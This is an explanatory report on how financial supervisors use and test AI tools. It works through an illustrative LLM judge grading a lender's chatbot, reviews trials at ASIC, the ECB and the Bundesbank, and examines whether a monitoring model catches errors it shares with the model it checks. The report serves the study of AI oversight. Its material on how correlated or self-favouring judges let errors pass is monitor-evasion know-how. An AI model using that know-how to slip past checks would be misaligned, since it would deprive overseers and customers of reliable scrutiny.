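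Most of the members that answered IOSCO's survey were not using AI to support their monitoring, and only a few authorities could do any monitoring in real time. Some of those few use AI to analyse trading behaviour. When an AI model placed the trades, the supervisor's AI is in a sense already checking the firm's AI, but it examines the trades rather than the model and could raise the same alert about a human trader.

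Live monitoring also gives someone a chance to stop the harm, while an examiner who reads the log a month later can only identify who lost money. Nathanail told IA talks AI that supervisors would still expect a firm to have a way to shut its AI down, like the kill switches and circuit breakers that markets already use.

### Grading a lender's chatbot with an LLM judge

An LLM judge needs only the answers and the information required to mark them. It is faster than an examiner, but it can't detect anything that the text leaves out.

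Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether a consumer lender's chatbot follows the conduct rules, which require clear information about costs and fair treatment of borrowers in financial difficulty. The supervisor sends the chatbot 1,000 simulated customer questions, and an LLM judge grades the answers. The numbers that follow are invented to show where errors can occur.

The first errors can arise when the questions are written. The supervisor decides that half should come from borrowers who are struggling to repay, since bad answers would hurt them most, and has an LLM draft the text. The drafts are probably too tidy, because a real borrower may ramble through four messages before mentioning that the bailiffs are coming on Tuesday. The test may also miss subjects that nobody thought to include, such as what happens to a joint loan after a divorce.

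Next, the supervisor sends the questions through a test account that the lender has set up. The account may run an older version of the chatbot, or lack the record of missed payments that would change the live system's answers. If the lender can tell which questions come from the supervisor, examiners may get better answers than customers do. A single reply to each question is also weak evidence of how the chatbot usually answers.

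The supervisor then collects the chatbot's answers. In one, the chatbot tells a borrower, "I have paused your payments for a month." That is a good answer if it is true, but only the lender's loan system shows whether the payments stopped, and the judge has no access to that system.

Conduct rules use words like "fair" and "clear", so before grading can start, staff must turn them into specific checks, such as whether an answer gives the total cost and whether it mentions free debt advice. An answer can pass both checks and still mention the debt advice only after six paragraphs about a new loan. A short, helpful answer might fail because it left out a cost the customer had not asked about.

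The judge also needs the facts. Without the price list, it can't tell that the chatbot is wrong to quote an interest rate of 19.9% for a loan that costs 24.9%. Even with the facts, it will make mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers break the rules, and the judge catches 40 of them but also wrongly flags 38 of the 950 that comply. It has then flagged 78 answers, which suggests a failure rate of 7.8% when the true rate is 5%.

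Examiners now read the 78 flagged answers and throw out the 38 false alarms. That leaves 40 mistakes, or 4% of the 1,000 answers, which is too low because the judge passed 10 other mistakes among the remaining 922. If the examiners also read a random 100 of those 922, they should expect to find about one miss, and they have roughly a one in three chance of finding none. A judge built on the same foundation model as the chatbot may also be more likely to miss the chatbot's mistakes.

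The last error is to assume that the chatbot fails as often with customers as it does in the test. Even the true rate of 5% applies only to the test questions, half of which came from struggling borrowers. If the chatbot failed on 8% of those and 2% of the rest, and struggling borrowers send only 5% of the questions the lender receives, it would fail on about 2.3% of real questions. The supervisor would therefore be wrong to announce that the chatbot misleads one customer in twenty. Any of these rates may change when the vendor next updates the model.

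The exercise is still worth doing because the examiners have read and confirmed 40 bad answers, and the lender has to account for each of them whatever the overall rate is. An LLM judge is much better suited to finding faults like these than to certifying that a chatbot has none.

### Testing schemes that authorities run

The FCA's AI Live Testing, the best documented of the current schemes, is for firms that want to try a mature prototype on real customers or in live markets. *AI Live Testing* (Towers, 2026) explains that the FCA looks at the whole AI system, which includes the model, the setting in which the firm uses it, the people who oversee it, and the controls on its inputs and outputs. This is sensible because the same model might be harmless when it summarises meetings but dangerous when it recommends investments.

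Firms go through three phases, starting with discovery. In the second, the FCA reviews how the firm plans to test and monitor the system, and whether the plan deals with the main risks. In the final phase, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing revised terms of reference*, the firm tests the system in the live market, and a joint evaluation of the findings follows. The FCA may ask for monitoring data. It also wants to explore what its *FS25/5* (2025) calls "output-driven validation", which presumably means judging a system by what it produces, as in the chatbot example.

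The first group of firms joined in October 2025. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, whose projects range from credit score insights for consumers to payments that AI agents make. They began testing in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how many faults the scheme finds.

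The FCA's technical partner, Advai, specialises in automated testing of AI systems, but it is unclear whether AI does any of the checking. Automated tests can use an LLM to judge the outputs, or they can be ordinary scripts that send inputs and compare the outputs with a list. The FCA's announcement does not specify which Advai uses.

AI Live Testing also differs from supervision in that firms volunteer for it. Finadium's *Firms think UK FCA's AI Live Testing could help overcome "PoC paralysis"* reports that the firms that responded to the FCA's proposal wanted the testing kept separate from their dealings with supervisors. Firms are likely to be more open about faults if the people they tell cannot punish them. But a lender with an error-prone chatbot has little reason to volunteer.

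Authorities in Asia also have schemes to help firms innovate safely, which is a different task from examining them. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority runs a sandbox where banks try out generative AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has an AI partnership with the FCA. The FCA's *Regulatory fees and levies* describes the partnership as a way to support safe innovation and help firms expand between the two countries.

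The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor*, which involves the FCA and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, comes closest to giving supervisors their own means of examining a firm's AI. The planned prototype would use explainability methods to show which factors influenced a model's decision and how much the decision would change if those factors changed. Supervisors could then check, without relying on a bank's own charts, whether the bank treats similar customers alike. Fernández and colleagues cite Noor as an example of the most advanced way for supervisors to use AI.

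Noor is still at an early stage. Its organisers held workshops with supervisors and firms, and report in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's study that explainability practices are not standardised and that there is no common "supervisory language" for discussing them. Explainability methods are easier to apply to a credit model, which has a fixed list of inputs, than to a chatbot, which can receive any sentence. If a tool shows that postcode was the main factor in a credit refusal, the supervisor must still decide whether that is acceptable. Another BIS Innovation Hub experiment, *Project AISE*, instead uses synthetic data to explore how AI could help supervisors with their own analysis, with examples from retail payments.

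As of December 2026, no authority appears to have published a case of using its own AI tool to examine a firm's AI system in routine supervision. Some may be doing so privately, since authorities seldom publish what they find in examinations. Without published cases, however, outsiders cannot work out how often such a tool is right.

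## How often supervisors' tools are wrong

There are few published tests of supervisors' AI tools. The detailed ones cover tools that read or search documents, so they are evidence about using AI to supervise firms, not about examining the firms' own AI. Most are small or used models that newer models now outperform.

### Reliability, usefulness and satisfaction

An authority has to measure a tool's misses and false alarms together, because it is easy to reduce one by accepting more of the other. A tool that flagged every firm would miss no problems, but it would raise a false alarm about every healthy firm. Many tools give each firm a risk score, and examiners look more closely at firms that score above a threshold the authority sets. Lowering the threshold catches more of the firms in trouble but also flags more of the healthy ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind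 of mistake does. A false alarm about a small broker may waste three days of an examiner's time, while a miss at a bank may mean depositors lose their savings.

A reliable tool should also give the same answer each time it gets the same documents. If an LLM rates a recovery plan as complete on Monday and incomplete on Tuesday, the authority can tell that one of the ratings is wrong without knowing which. Staff can easily test for this by running the tool several times on the same file. However, consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since a tool may overlook the same missing paragraph in every run.

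A tool may also do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. Suppose developers tune a tool on banks that failed slowly as their loans went bad. Supervisors could learn little from its test scores about how it would handle a bank whose depositors withdraw their money over a weekend. They probably need the most help with problems they have not seen before, which a test on past cases cannot include.

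A tool's usefulness is separate from its accuracy. A summary with two mistakes may still save an examiner an hour if she also reads the original, and a tool that makes no mistakes is of little use if it flags only the banks that everyone already worries about. Studies of AI in office work often measure usefulness. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) cites an experiment in which professionals using ChatGPT finished press releases, short reports and emails in 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. Those results are a good reason to let supervisors draft letters with a chatbot, but a well-written letter can still rest on a misread balance sheet. Staff satisfaction is even weaker evidence of accuracy, because staff can be pleased with a fluent summary without knowing what it left out.

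### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a tool that catches most problems can produce mostly false alarms if the problems are rare. Suppose an authority oversees 2,000 firms, and 20 of them have a serious problem. If its tool finds 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it flags 16 firms correctly and 198 wrongly.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 198 | 214 |
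| Not flagged | 4 | 1,782 | 1,786 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Only 16 of the 214 flags are right, or about one in 13, because healthy firms outnumber troubled ones by 99 to 1. A tenth of the healthy firms is a much bigger group than four fifths of the troubled ones. Cutting false alarms would help far more than making the tool more sensitive. If the tool found all 20 troubled firms, 20 of its 218 flags would be right, or only 9%. If it still found 16 troubled firms but wrongly flagged 1% of healthy firms instead of 10%, 16 of about 36 flags would be right, or about 44%.

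A single accuracy figure does not show all this. The tool classifies 1,798 of the 2,000 firms correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate, even though a tool that never flagged any firm would be 99% accurate.

The authority may still be right to use the tool. If examiners visit 50 firms chosen at random from the whole list, they should expect to find about one serious problem in every two rounds of visits. If they choose the 50 at random from the flagged firms, they should expect to find three or four in each round. The tool is useful for deciding which firms to visit first, but a flag from it is poor grounds for penalising anyone.

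If examiners visit only the 214 flagged firms, they will not find the four troubled firms that the tool missed. The authority's files would record 16 serious problems, just as they would if 200 firms had been in trouble and the tool had missed 184 of them. Later retraining the tool on these inspection results can make the problem worse, because the data would not include the missed firms as examples of what to look for.

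Visiting some unflagged firms at random would be of limited help. If examiners picked 100 of the 1,786 unflagged firms, they would have about a one in five chance of including any of the four problem firms the tool missed. For a 90% chance, they would have to visit nearly 800. When a tool is this good and problems are this rare, an authority can't realistically measure the tool's misses through random visits alone, which is one argument for seeded tests.

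### The Australian trial of 2024

The best-known test of AI on the kind of work financial regulators do took place in early 2024, when the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) tried out an LLM for summarising public submissions. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* describes the design, which was simple and fairly strong. Ten ASIC staff of varying seniority got the same task as the model, with similar instructions. Reviewers then graded the summaries of five submissions without knowing that AI had written some of them.

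The human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 and the AI summaries 35, according to the passages of ASIC's report that Riotact (2024) quotes. The gap was much wider on some criteria than on others. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the AI summaries got 10 out of 15 for coherence, close to the human summaries' 12. But they got only 5 out of 15 for identifying recommendations on how to regulate conflicts of interest. People were also far better at finding references to ASIC's documents in a long submission. One assessor complained that the AI "made strange choices about what to highlight".

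The AI summaries read almost as well as the human ones but often left out what the regulator was looking for, and someone who read only the summary could not have noticed the omission.

The scores are now mostly of historical interest. ASIC tested one model, Llama2-70B, with one set of instructions, and LLMs have improved enormously since then. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, Amazon Web Services, which ran the trial, pointed out that other promising models came out while it was under way. ASIC itself expected later models to do better. An authority could still learn a lot by repeating the trial with a current model, although it should use more than five documents and should not treat its own staff's summaries as the ground truth, since those by ASIC's staff lost nearly a fifth of the available points.

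### A search tool at the ECB

A later test comes from the ECB. Banks may calculate their capital requirements with their own models if supervisors approve them. Inspectors investigate each model and write up their findings, and other supervisors then decide what conditions to attach to the approval. To treat banks with the same fault alike, those supervisors need to find earlier cases. Aarab (2025), in *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors*, tested a tool that takes a new finding and searches about 7,000 old ones for the most similar. The tool reads only the inspectors' written findings, not the banks' models.

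One of Aarab's measures, mean reciprocal rank, reflects how near the top of its list the tool puts the first relevant case. A search scores 1 if the first result is relevant, a half if the first relevant result comes second, a third if it comes third, and so on. The measure is the average of these scores over all searches. The best version of the tool scored 0.93. It combined a language model with keyword search and a filter that kept only findings under similar articles of banking law.

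Simpler versions of the tool did almost as well. Keyword search with the same filter also scored 0.93, and even picking at random from the findings that passed the filter scored 0.63. On a second measure, which takes account of all the known relevant cases, the full tool scored 0.83 and filtered keyword search scored 0.82. The language model made a larger difference without the filter, but an authority that already records which article each finding falls under could get nearly all of the benefit from keyword search, a much older technology.

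The scores may also be too high for every version. Nobody had labelled every match among the 7,000 findings, so Aarab tested the tool on random samples of the database, with the known matches added. This reduces the risk of marking the tool down for a good match that nobody had labelled, but it also leaves far fewer irrelevant findings for the tool to confuse with the right ones.

For a more realistic check, experts judged the top ten results for seven findings, a number Aarab kept small for lack of time. The full tool scored 0.82 and keyword search 0.75. With only seven searches, moving a single relevant case from second place to first would produce a gap of that size, so the difference is little evidence that one version is better.

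Mean reciprocal rank also depends only on the position of the first relevant case. Suppose the ECB had been lenient towards a fault twice and strict five times. A list with one lenient case at the top and no strict ones would get a perfect score, and a supervisor who relied on it would draft the wrong conditions. Aarab also warns that supervisors may struggle to find comparable precedents when the rules change, so the tool is likely to be weakest just after a reform, when they most want guidance.

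### Checking collateral at the Bundesbank

The most informative recent test concerns lending by the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, rather than its supervision of firms. The Bundesbank takes securities as collateral when it lends to a bank, and staff must check that each security meets the rules. The evidence may be scattered through a prospectus hundreds of pages long, sometimes in German and English side by side. Supervisors' review tools do much the same job when they compare a firm's documents with a list of requirements.

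*LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) simplifies the eligibility rules to six criteria. These cover the currency, the type of security, whether the principal is a fixed amount, whether the issuer repays it in full, how the interest works, and whether other debts take priority. An LLM extracts the relevant passages, puts them into a standard form and interprets them. Ordinary software then combines the results and accepts the security only if it meets all six.

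Two people separately annotated each of the 145 prospectuses in the test set, which gave 285 usable test cases, 82 of them ineligible. The better of two LLMs rejected about 18% of the eligible securities, and about 9% of the securities it accepted were ineligible.

About 71% of the securities in the test were eligible, so accepting all of them would have been right 71% of the time. An earlier tool, which labelled words and phrases instead of generating text, did no better. It was right 70% of the time, although it did very well on simple items such as the principal. The LLMs' 91% is a real improvement, but the share of acceptances that are correct will be lower if ineligible securities are more common in practice than in the test.

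The rate of false alarms is high partly because a security must pass every check. If each of six checks wrongly failed 3% of good securities, and the mistakes were unrelated, only about 83% of good securities would pass. Under the same assumptions, a supervisor's tool that compares a recovery plan with 40 requirements would wrongly find fault with about 70% of good plans. Hamotskyi and colleagues defend their system's caution by arguing that a person can review the doubtful cases, whereas accepting a bad security exposes the central bank to losses.

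The system can also be right for the wrong reason. If the LLM extracts the wrong sum of money from a prospectus, but that sum happens to be fixed, the security still passes the check for a fixed principal and the final score counts this as a success. To catch such cases, Hamotskyi and colleagues compared the extracted passages with the annotators'. Simple text matching worked surprisingly well, but it treats "10,000" and "100,000" as nearly identical, so they also had a third LLM grade the extracted passages. Spot checks of its grades found no systematic problem, but the researchers had not yet compared them with human grades, so its error rate is unknown.

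Both LLMs that read the prospectuses date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The published scores don't include a measure of how much the results varied between runs.

### Longer documents, lower scores

The Bundesbank test also found that the models performed better on shorter prospectuses, even though they could take in the full text of the long ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a wider range of financial documents. It is a benchmark, or standard test, of how well LLMs find errors, and does not test any supervisor's tool. Its F1 scores combine the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model flagged, so a model gets 100% only if it flags every real error and nothing else.

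| Type of document | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Industry research reports | 60% |
| Stock research reports | 58% |
| Regulatory documents | 50% |
| Tender announcements | 45% |
| Insurance contracts | 39% |
| Legal documents | 29% |
| Company bylaws | 17% |
| Listing prospectuses | 15% |
| Bond prospectuses | 10% |

The research reports at the top of the table are very short, and the bylaws and prospectuses at the bottom are the longest. Unfortunately, the documents supervisors read are more like those at the bottom. The models do better on regulatory documents than the length of those documents would predict, probably because they had seen similar rules in training. If so, their scores on these documents are a poor guide to how they would handle a new regulation.

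These numbers understate what the best current models can do, because the benchmark includes small and older models such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. The decline with length is more informative than the numbers themselves.

A low F1 score also doesn't show which kind of mistake the model makes. The imaginary tool that flagged 214 firms and found 16 of the 20 in trouble has an F1 score of about 14%. A tool that found one real error, missed twelve others and raised no false alarms would have the same score. An authority might use the first to choose which firms to visit, but the second would be dangerous because examiners would assume there were no errors when it raised no alarm. Buyers therefore need to know the rates of misses and false alarms separately.

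### Wrong answers and missed problems

In Prenio's 2025 survey of 42 authorities, inaccuracy and user acceptance were the two main obstacles authorities named to making generative AI part of supervision. The two are connected, since a supervisor who catches a chatbot inventing a rule may stop using it. Staff also need to be able to justify a supervisory decision, which is difficult if they can't explain where the tool's answer came from. Prenio expects both obstacles to grow as authorities move on to harder tasks.

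Some authorities in the same survey, however, listed more accurate information among the benefits of generative AI. Prenio suggests that hallucinations may worry them less while staff use the tool only as a reference they can ignore. That seems plausible, but it also means that their experience so far is a poor guide to what would happen if a process depended on the tool.

Missed problems are harder to notice than wrong answers, and many result from the data that the authority gives the tool. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper by Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025), describes authorities that still collect returns by email, have no common reporting standards, or let each department design its own forms. The resulting data can be poor even when firms are hiding nothing. Many returns also contain only totals. If a bank reports the total value of its overdue loans, no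 model can detect from that figure that most of them went to companies owned by one director.

AI tools can also miss information that the authority already has. Chiu and Prenio (2026), in *High expectation but low integration?*, surveyed 43 authorities about the systems they use to collect data, analyse risks, monitor compliance and manage their work. Only 8 had fully connected these systems, 15 had connected some of them, and 20 had connected none. When systems are not connected, findings about the same risk from different inspections can be stored in different places. An AI tool that searches only one of those places may correctly report that it found no earlier warnings about a bank's cyber defences, and the authority may miss a warning that an inspector filed elsewhere two years ago.

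### Shelved and unused tools

ASIC dropped its summarising tool immediately after the 2024 pilot, according to FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*, and its chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate inquiry that he was dissatisfied with the summaries. The assessment had also raised the concern that checking the tool's work might take staff more time than the tool saved. Although the project failed, the pilot was still useful because ASIC found the weakness before anyone relied on the tool.

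Few failures are as well documented. *Making suptech work*, the BIS study of 112 authorities, counts tools at each stage of development. The average authority had 4.7 early trials of whether an idea was feasible, 2.8 working prototypes and 6.9 deployed tools. These figures don't give a failure rate, because the study counted tools at one moment and didn't follow individual projects to see how many were abandoned. An abandoned project like ASIC's would probably not be counted at all.

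*Making suptech work* found that 41% of the 76 authorities that answered had at least started exploring AI, but only five (6.6%) had fully deployed it. Some of the others were surely just at an early stage. Authorities in the study also reported an average of about eight difficulties each in designing and deploying tools.

A deployed tool may also go unused. According to the BIS summary of Prenio's 2024 research on suptech, it "remains unclear" whether deployed tools have become critical to supervision. Supervisors were still discussing the problem in November 2026, when Central Banking published *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say*.

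In Chiu and Prenio's survey, more than 40% of authorities named old IT systems, systems that do not work together, and poor data among their main difficulties, but in interviews authorities talked more about staff and vendors. Good supervisors are cautious and sceptical, which Chiu and Prenio suggest makes them slow to adopt new tools, particularly if they think a vendor with little knowledge of supervision made the decisions. Some vendors do know little about supervision. An authority can spend months teaching consultants how it works and still end up with a tool that does not fit its needs.

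Usage figures cannot show whether staff are right to be sceptical of a tool. They might ignore it because it misses things they catch, or because it catches things they would prefer not to deal with. Chiu and Prenio argue that authorities should judge these projects by how effective supervision has become, not just by how well the technology was implemented. That is the right standard, but applying it requires authorities to measure whether the tool was right about the firms, and most do not.

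### Mistakes that reach a firm

It is not publicly known how often an AI tool has led an authority to make a wrong decision about a firm, such as fining it for a breach that never happened or leaving a dangerous bank alone. Surveys of suptech mostly cover tools, benefits and obstacles, and an authority can answer questions on those topics without mentioning its wrong decisions.

The lack of well-documented incidents is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because supervision is largely confidential. This is partly to prevent news of a weakness from starting a run on a bank. A bank may persuade its supervisor to withdraw an unjustified demand without anyone outside hearing of it. The bank may not even know that AI was involved. If an LLM wrongly summarised the bank's policy as lacking a required control, the bank would see only a letter asking it to add one. The authority might not know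 that AI caused the mistake either, since the examiner who signed the letter may remember it as her own.

Confidentiality hides missed problems even better. When a bank collapses, an inquiry may ask why supervisors did not act sooner. Investigators would have to look very closely to discover, for example, that a tool had ranked the bank 900th on a list and examiners had read only the first 200 entries.

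So far, a person has usually reviewed a tool's output before it affected a firm, but this is starting to change. Chiu and Prenio describe an authority that has deployed an AI agent to handle firms' regulatory applications. The agent checks whether an application is complete and looks up data on the applicant. It can then return the application for revision, pass it to a supervisor or approve it. They give no error rate for the agent. The authority will probably hear about applications that are wrongly returned, because firms will complain, but firms are unlikely to report approvals they should not have received.

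## Whether a model can check a similar model

No supervisor has the staff to read everything that a large bank's AI produces, so supervisors may want a second model to check the first. The usual objection is that the two models may be too similar. People who raise it often mix up three separate worries: that a model can't validate itself, that related models share blind spots, and that someone would then have to check the second model.

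A model that reviews its own work can catch some of its mistakes, because some are random slips that it would not repeat. If a chatbot quotes an early repayment fee of £30 once and £45 in the next four runs, the lender can tell that something is wrong. But if the model has misread the rule on these fees, it will probably misread it in every run, and a self-review will confirm the mistake. *Bot's job?*, a Risk.net article, reports that some quants (specialists in financial mathematics) doubt that banks' AI can validate their own models, while supervisors cautiously welcome the idea.

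When asked to explain its answer, an LLM can describe steps other than the ones it followed. *Response to Consultation*, which the consultancy MSP Advisory sent to the Financial Stability Board in 2026, recommends treating such explanations as unverified self-reports. They can help an examiner decide where to look, but they don't prove how the model reached its answer.

The problem of who checks the checker is older than AI. Auditors check a company's accounts, and other bodies check the auditors. A chain of checks can end when someone compares the output with a record that no model produced, such as a price list or a record of payments. Adding another model helps only if it is right in cases where the earlier ones were wrong. In the Bundesbank's test on securities prospectuses, the final check came from an LLM judge with an unknown error rate.

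Shared blind spots are harder to deal with, because two models can come from separate teams, carry different names and still fail together.

### The circularity argument

The case against using AI to check similar AI has four premises:

1. Supervisors and firms draw on the same few foundation models.
2. Related models make mistakes on the same cases.
3. When the overseeing model shares a mistake with the overseen model, it raises no flag.
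4. Nothing else catches the mistake.

If all four are true, a supervisor's test may leave everyone more confident in a faulty system, because the foundation model is in effect checking itself.

This question applies mainly to supervisors who examine a firm's AI. A tool that reads a bank's recovery plan is checking a model's work only if the bank used an LLM to write the plan. In that case, a related LLM might miss the same gaps in the plan as the LLM that wrote it.

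### Shared vendors

The best figures on how far supervisors and firms rely on the same vendors come from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, 69% of all respondents relied on OpenAI, just over half used Google's models and just over a third used Anthropic's. The 69% is weak evidence about supervisors, because the survey covered only 130 authorities, compared with about 350 financial firms and more than 140 AI vendors.

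OpenAI's share was 48% among regulators and 76% among firms. If the two groups choose their vendors independently, there is about a 36% chance that a regulator and a firm picked at random both use it. The chance that they share at least one vendor is higher, because they may also have Google or Anthropic in common.

The 36% figure doesn't measure how often a supervisor's tool and the system it examines share a model. A bank may use OpenAI's models only to help its programmers, and score its loans with a model it built itself, as the 13 banks in the European workshops generally did. Sharing a model is much more plausible for customer chatbots and AI agents, which firms often build on rented LLMs. Even then, a supervisor may not know which model a chatbot uses, because the chatbot's vendor can rent the model from another company.

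The overlap between supervisors' models and banks' models will probably grow. The survey calls for regulators to adopt agentic AI to match the systems they oversee, according to The Standard. Few authorities could afford to train their own foundation model, so most would have to rent one from the companies that already supply the banks.

The Financial Stability Board describes the markets for cloud services and hardware, like those for AI models, as highly concentrated, and some providers operate in several of these markets at once. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) notes that the Board had named dependence on outside vendors as a key vulnerability in 2024 and returned to the subject in October 2025. Much of this concern is about outages. If a vendor's service fails, a bank's chatbot and the supervisor's tool for testing it could stop working at the same time. Everyone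 would notice such an outage, but a mistake that both systems share can go unnoticed for years.

### How correlation hides errors

A short formula shows how much correlated errors matter. Let p be the share of decisions that the firm's model gets wrong. Let q be the share that the checking model gets wrong, either by passing a bad decision or by flagging a good one. The correlation between their errors, r, is zero if the errors are unrelated and rises as the two models err on the same cases more often. Then

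P(both wrong) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. The checker is wrong about a bad decision only when it passes that decision, so the result is the share of all decisions that are bad and go undetected.

Suppose that each model is wrong 5% of the time and the firm's model makes a million decisions.

| | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.5) |
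|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions by the firm's model | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Caught by the checker | 47,500 | 23,750 |
| Missed by the checker | 2,500 | 26,250 |
| Good decisions wrongly flagged | 47,500 | 23,750 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |

The correlated checker misses more than ten times as many bad decisions as the other checker, although the two are equally accurate. It may even look better to its users, because it raises half as many flags, the same share of them are right, and it matches the firm's model on about 95% of decisions instead of about 90%. An examiner who reads only the flagged cases could easily conclude that the firm's model has improved.

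Two models' errors can overlap even if the models are unrelated. In the earlier example of a lender's chatbot, the LLM judge graded 48 of 1,000 answers wrongly. If its errors had been unrelated to the chatbot's, it would have missed two or three of the 50 bad answers. It missed 10, because a bad answer that sounds confident and helpful is harder to grade than a good one. These figures give an r of about 0.16. If r were 0.5, the judge would have missed about 26.

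The supervisor could calculate this only because the example supplied the right grade for every answer. In practice, someone has to determine the right grades for a sample that includes answers the judge passed, because the calculation needs more than the number of disagreements between the two models.

A checker's accuracy can matter more than its independence. Suppose a firm's model makes a million decisions, 50,000 of them bad. A checker that is wrong on 1% of decisions would miss at most 10,000 of the bad ones, however closely it resembles the firm's model. An unrelated checker that is wrong on 30% of both good and bad decisions would miss 15,000 bad ones and wrongly flag 285,000 good ones. A supervisor should therefore be reluctant to replace an accurate checker with a much less accurate one merely because the second comes from a different vendor.

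### One checker at twenty banks

Correlation also matters when many firms use the same checker. Suppose 20 banks have the same fault in their AI systems, and each bank's checker has a 20% chance of missing it. On average, four banks will miss the fault whether they use one shared checker or 20 separate ones.

When 20 banks' models share a fault and each bank's checker has a 20% chance of missing it, the chance that every bank misses it depends on how similar the checkers are. If the checkers are unrelated, that chance is 0.2 to the 20th power, or about one in 95 trillion. At least one bank will almost certainly find the fault, and the supervisor can then warn the others. If all 20 banks use the same checker and it behaves the same way everywhere, there is a 20% chance that they all miss the fault.

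Real markets lie between these extremes. If the 20 banks were divided among three unrelated checkers, all three would miss the fault 0.8% of the time, so even a few unrelated checkers would help a great deal. But using three vendors might help less than that, because models from different vendors can still make the same mistakes.

### Experiments on related models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether LLM judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Each of 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions on 14 subjects twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how far its answers overlapped with those of each judge. Nine LLM judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key.

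A fair measure of similarity has to allow for chance, since two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, an existing measure on which the researchers built, does this as follows:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time have an expected overlap of 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the observed overlap for two models with that accuracy is 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5. For two models with the same error rate, error consistency equals r in the formula for missed errors. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect the probability each model gave to each option.

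All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of that is deserved, because an accurate model should get a high score and will also tend to resemble an accurate judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. (These correlations link similarity to scores. They are not estimates of r and do not belong in the formula.)

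In one example, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better on the multiple-choice questions, getting 51% right against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. A supervisor who used this judge to compare two lenders' chatbots built on these two models might have sent examiners to the wrong lender.

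Judges also gave higher scores to models from other developers if their answers were similar to the judge's own, so a supervisor can't rule out the bias just by checking who made each model. The bias was generally weaker for larger judges, whose scores followed accuracy more closely.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which directly supports the circularity argument. It was also higher between models that were individually accurate.

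Their measure matters most when a checker answers the question again and compares the results. Such a checker misses a mistake only if it gives the same wrong answer. If two models get a loan's total cost wrong but arrive at different sums, the disagreement is enough to alert an examiner. The measure treats all wrong answers alike, but Kim and colleagues point out that some are closer to the truth than others. Good models may give the same wrong answer because it is an easy mistake to make, and a human examiner could make it too.

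Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Better models may therefore not solve the problem, but the number of undetected errors can still fall. If both models are wrong 5% of the time and r is 0.5, they miss 26,250 errors in a million decisions. If both improve to 1% and r rises to 0.8, they miss about 8,000. The total falls by more than two thirds, which is better for customers, but the share of errors that go undetected rises from about half to 80%, which makes the supervisor's tool less useful.

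*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is the most relevant experiment for supervisors because it tests grading against written criteria, much as a supervisor would grade a chatbot against conduct rules. It compared LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds of judge tended to be wrong on the same cases, even with each vendor's more expensive models. A second decision model, from a different vendor and built on a different underlying model, had correlated errors on six of the seven sets of graded material that used ordered scales. The LLM judges also repeated nearly all the errors that the first decision model made with confidence.

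The study can't establish the cause. The judges may all read instructions too literally, share habits from similar training data, or be reluctant to award top grades. The criteria may also depend on unwritten conventions, and the human raters sometimes disagreed among themselves. The study's two decision models are also too few to represent all such models. If unwritten conventions are to blame, a supervisor could fix much of the problem by writing clearer criteria, but it couldn't change a habit the judges share from training.

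None of these experiments used a supervisor's tool or a financial firm's system. Goel and colleagues' judges had no answer key, so their results apply better to a judge that decides from its own knowledge whether a chatbot has explained a rule correctly than to one that is given the rule. The models in that experiment are also well behind today's, so the effect sizes are dated. There is good evidence that related models share errors and that models from different vendors do too, but nobody appears to have published a value of r for a supervisor's tool and the firm's system it examines.

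### When checking is easier than answering

A model that checks a similar model by redoing its work is likely to fail on the same cases, but many checks are easier than the original job. To quote the right interest rate, a lender's chatbot may have to work out which of 30 loans a customer is asking about and find the current rate for it. A checker that has the price list and the customer's loan number only has to compare two figures. Even if the two models were identical, the checker would catch most wrong rates.

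Citations help in the same way. If a chatbot says that section 12 of the loan agreement allows a payment holiday, the judge can read section 12 to check the claim.

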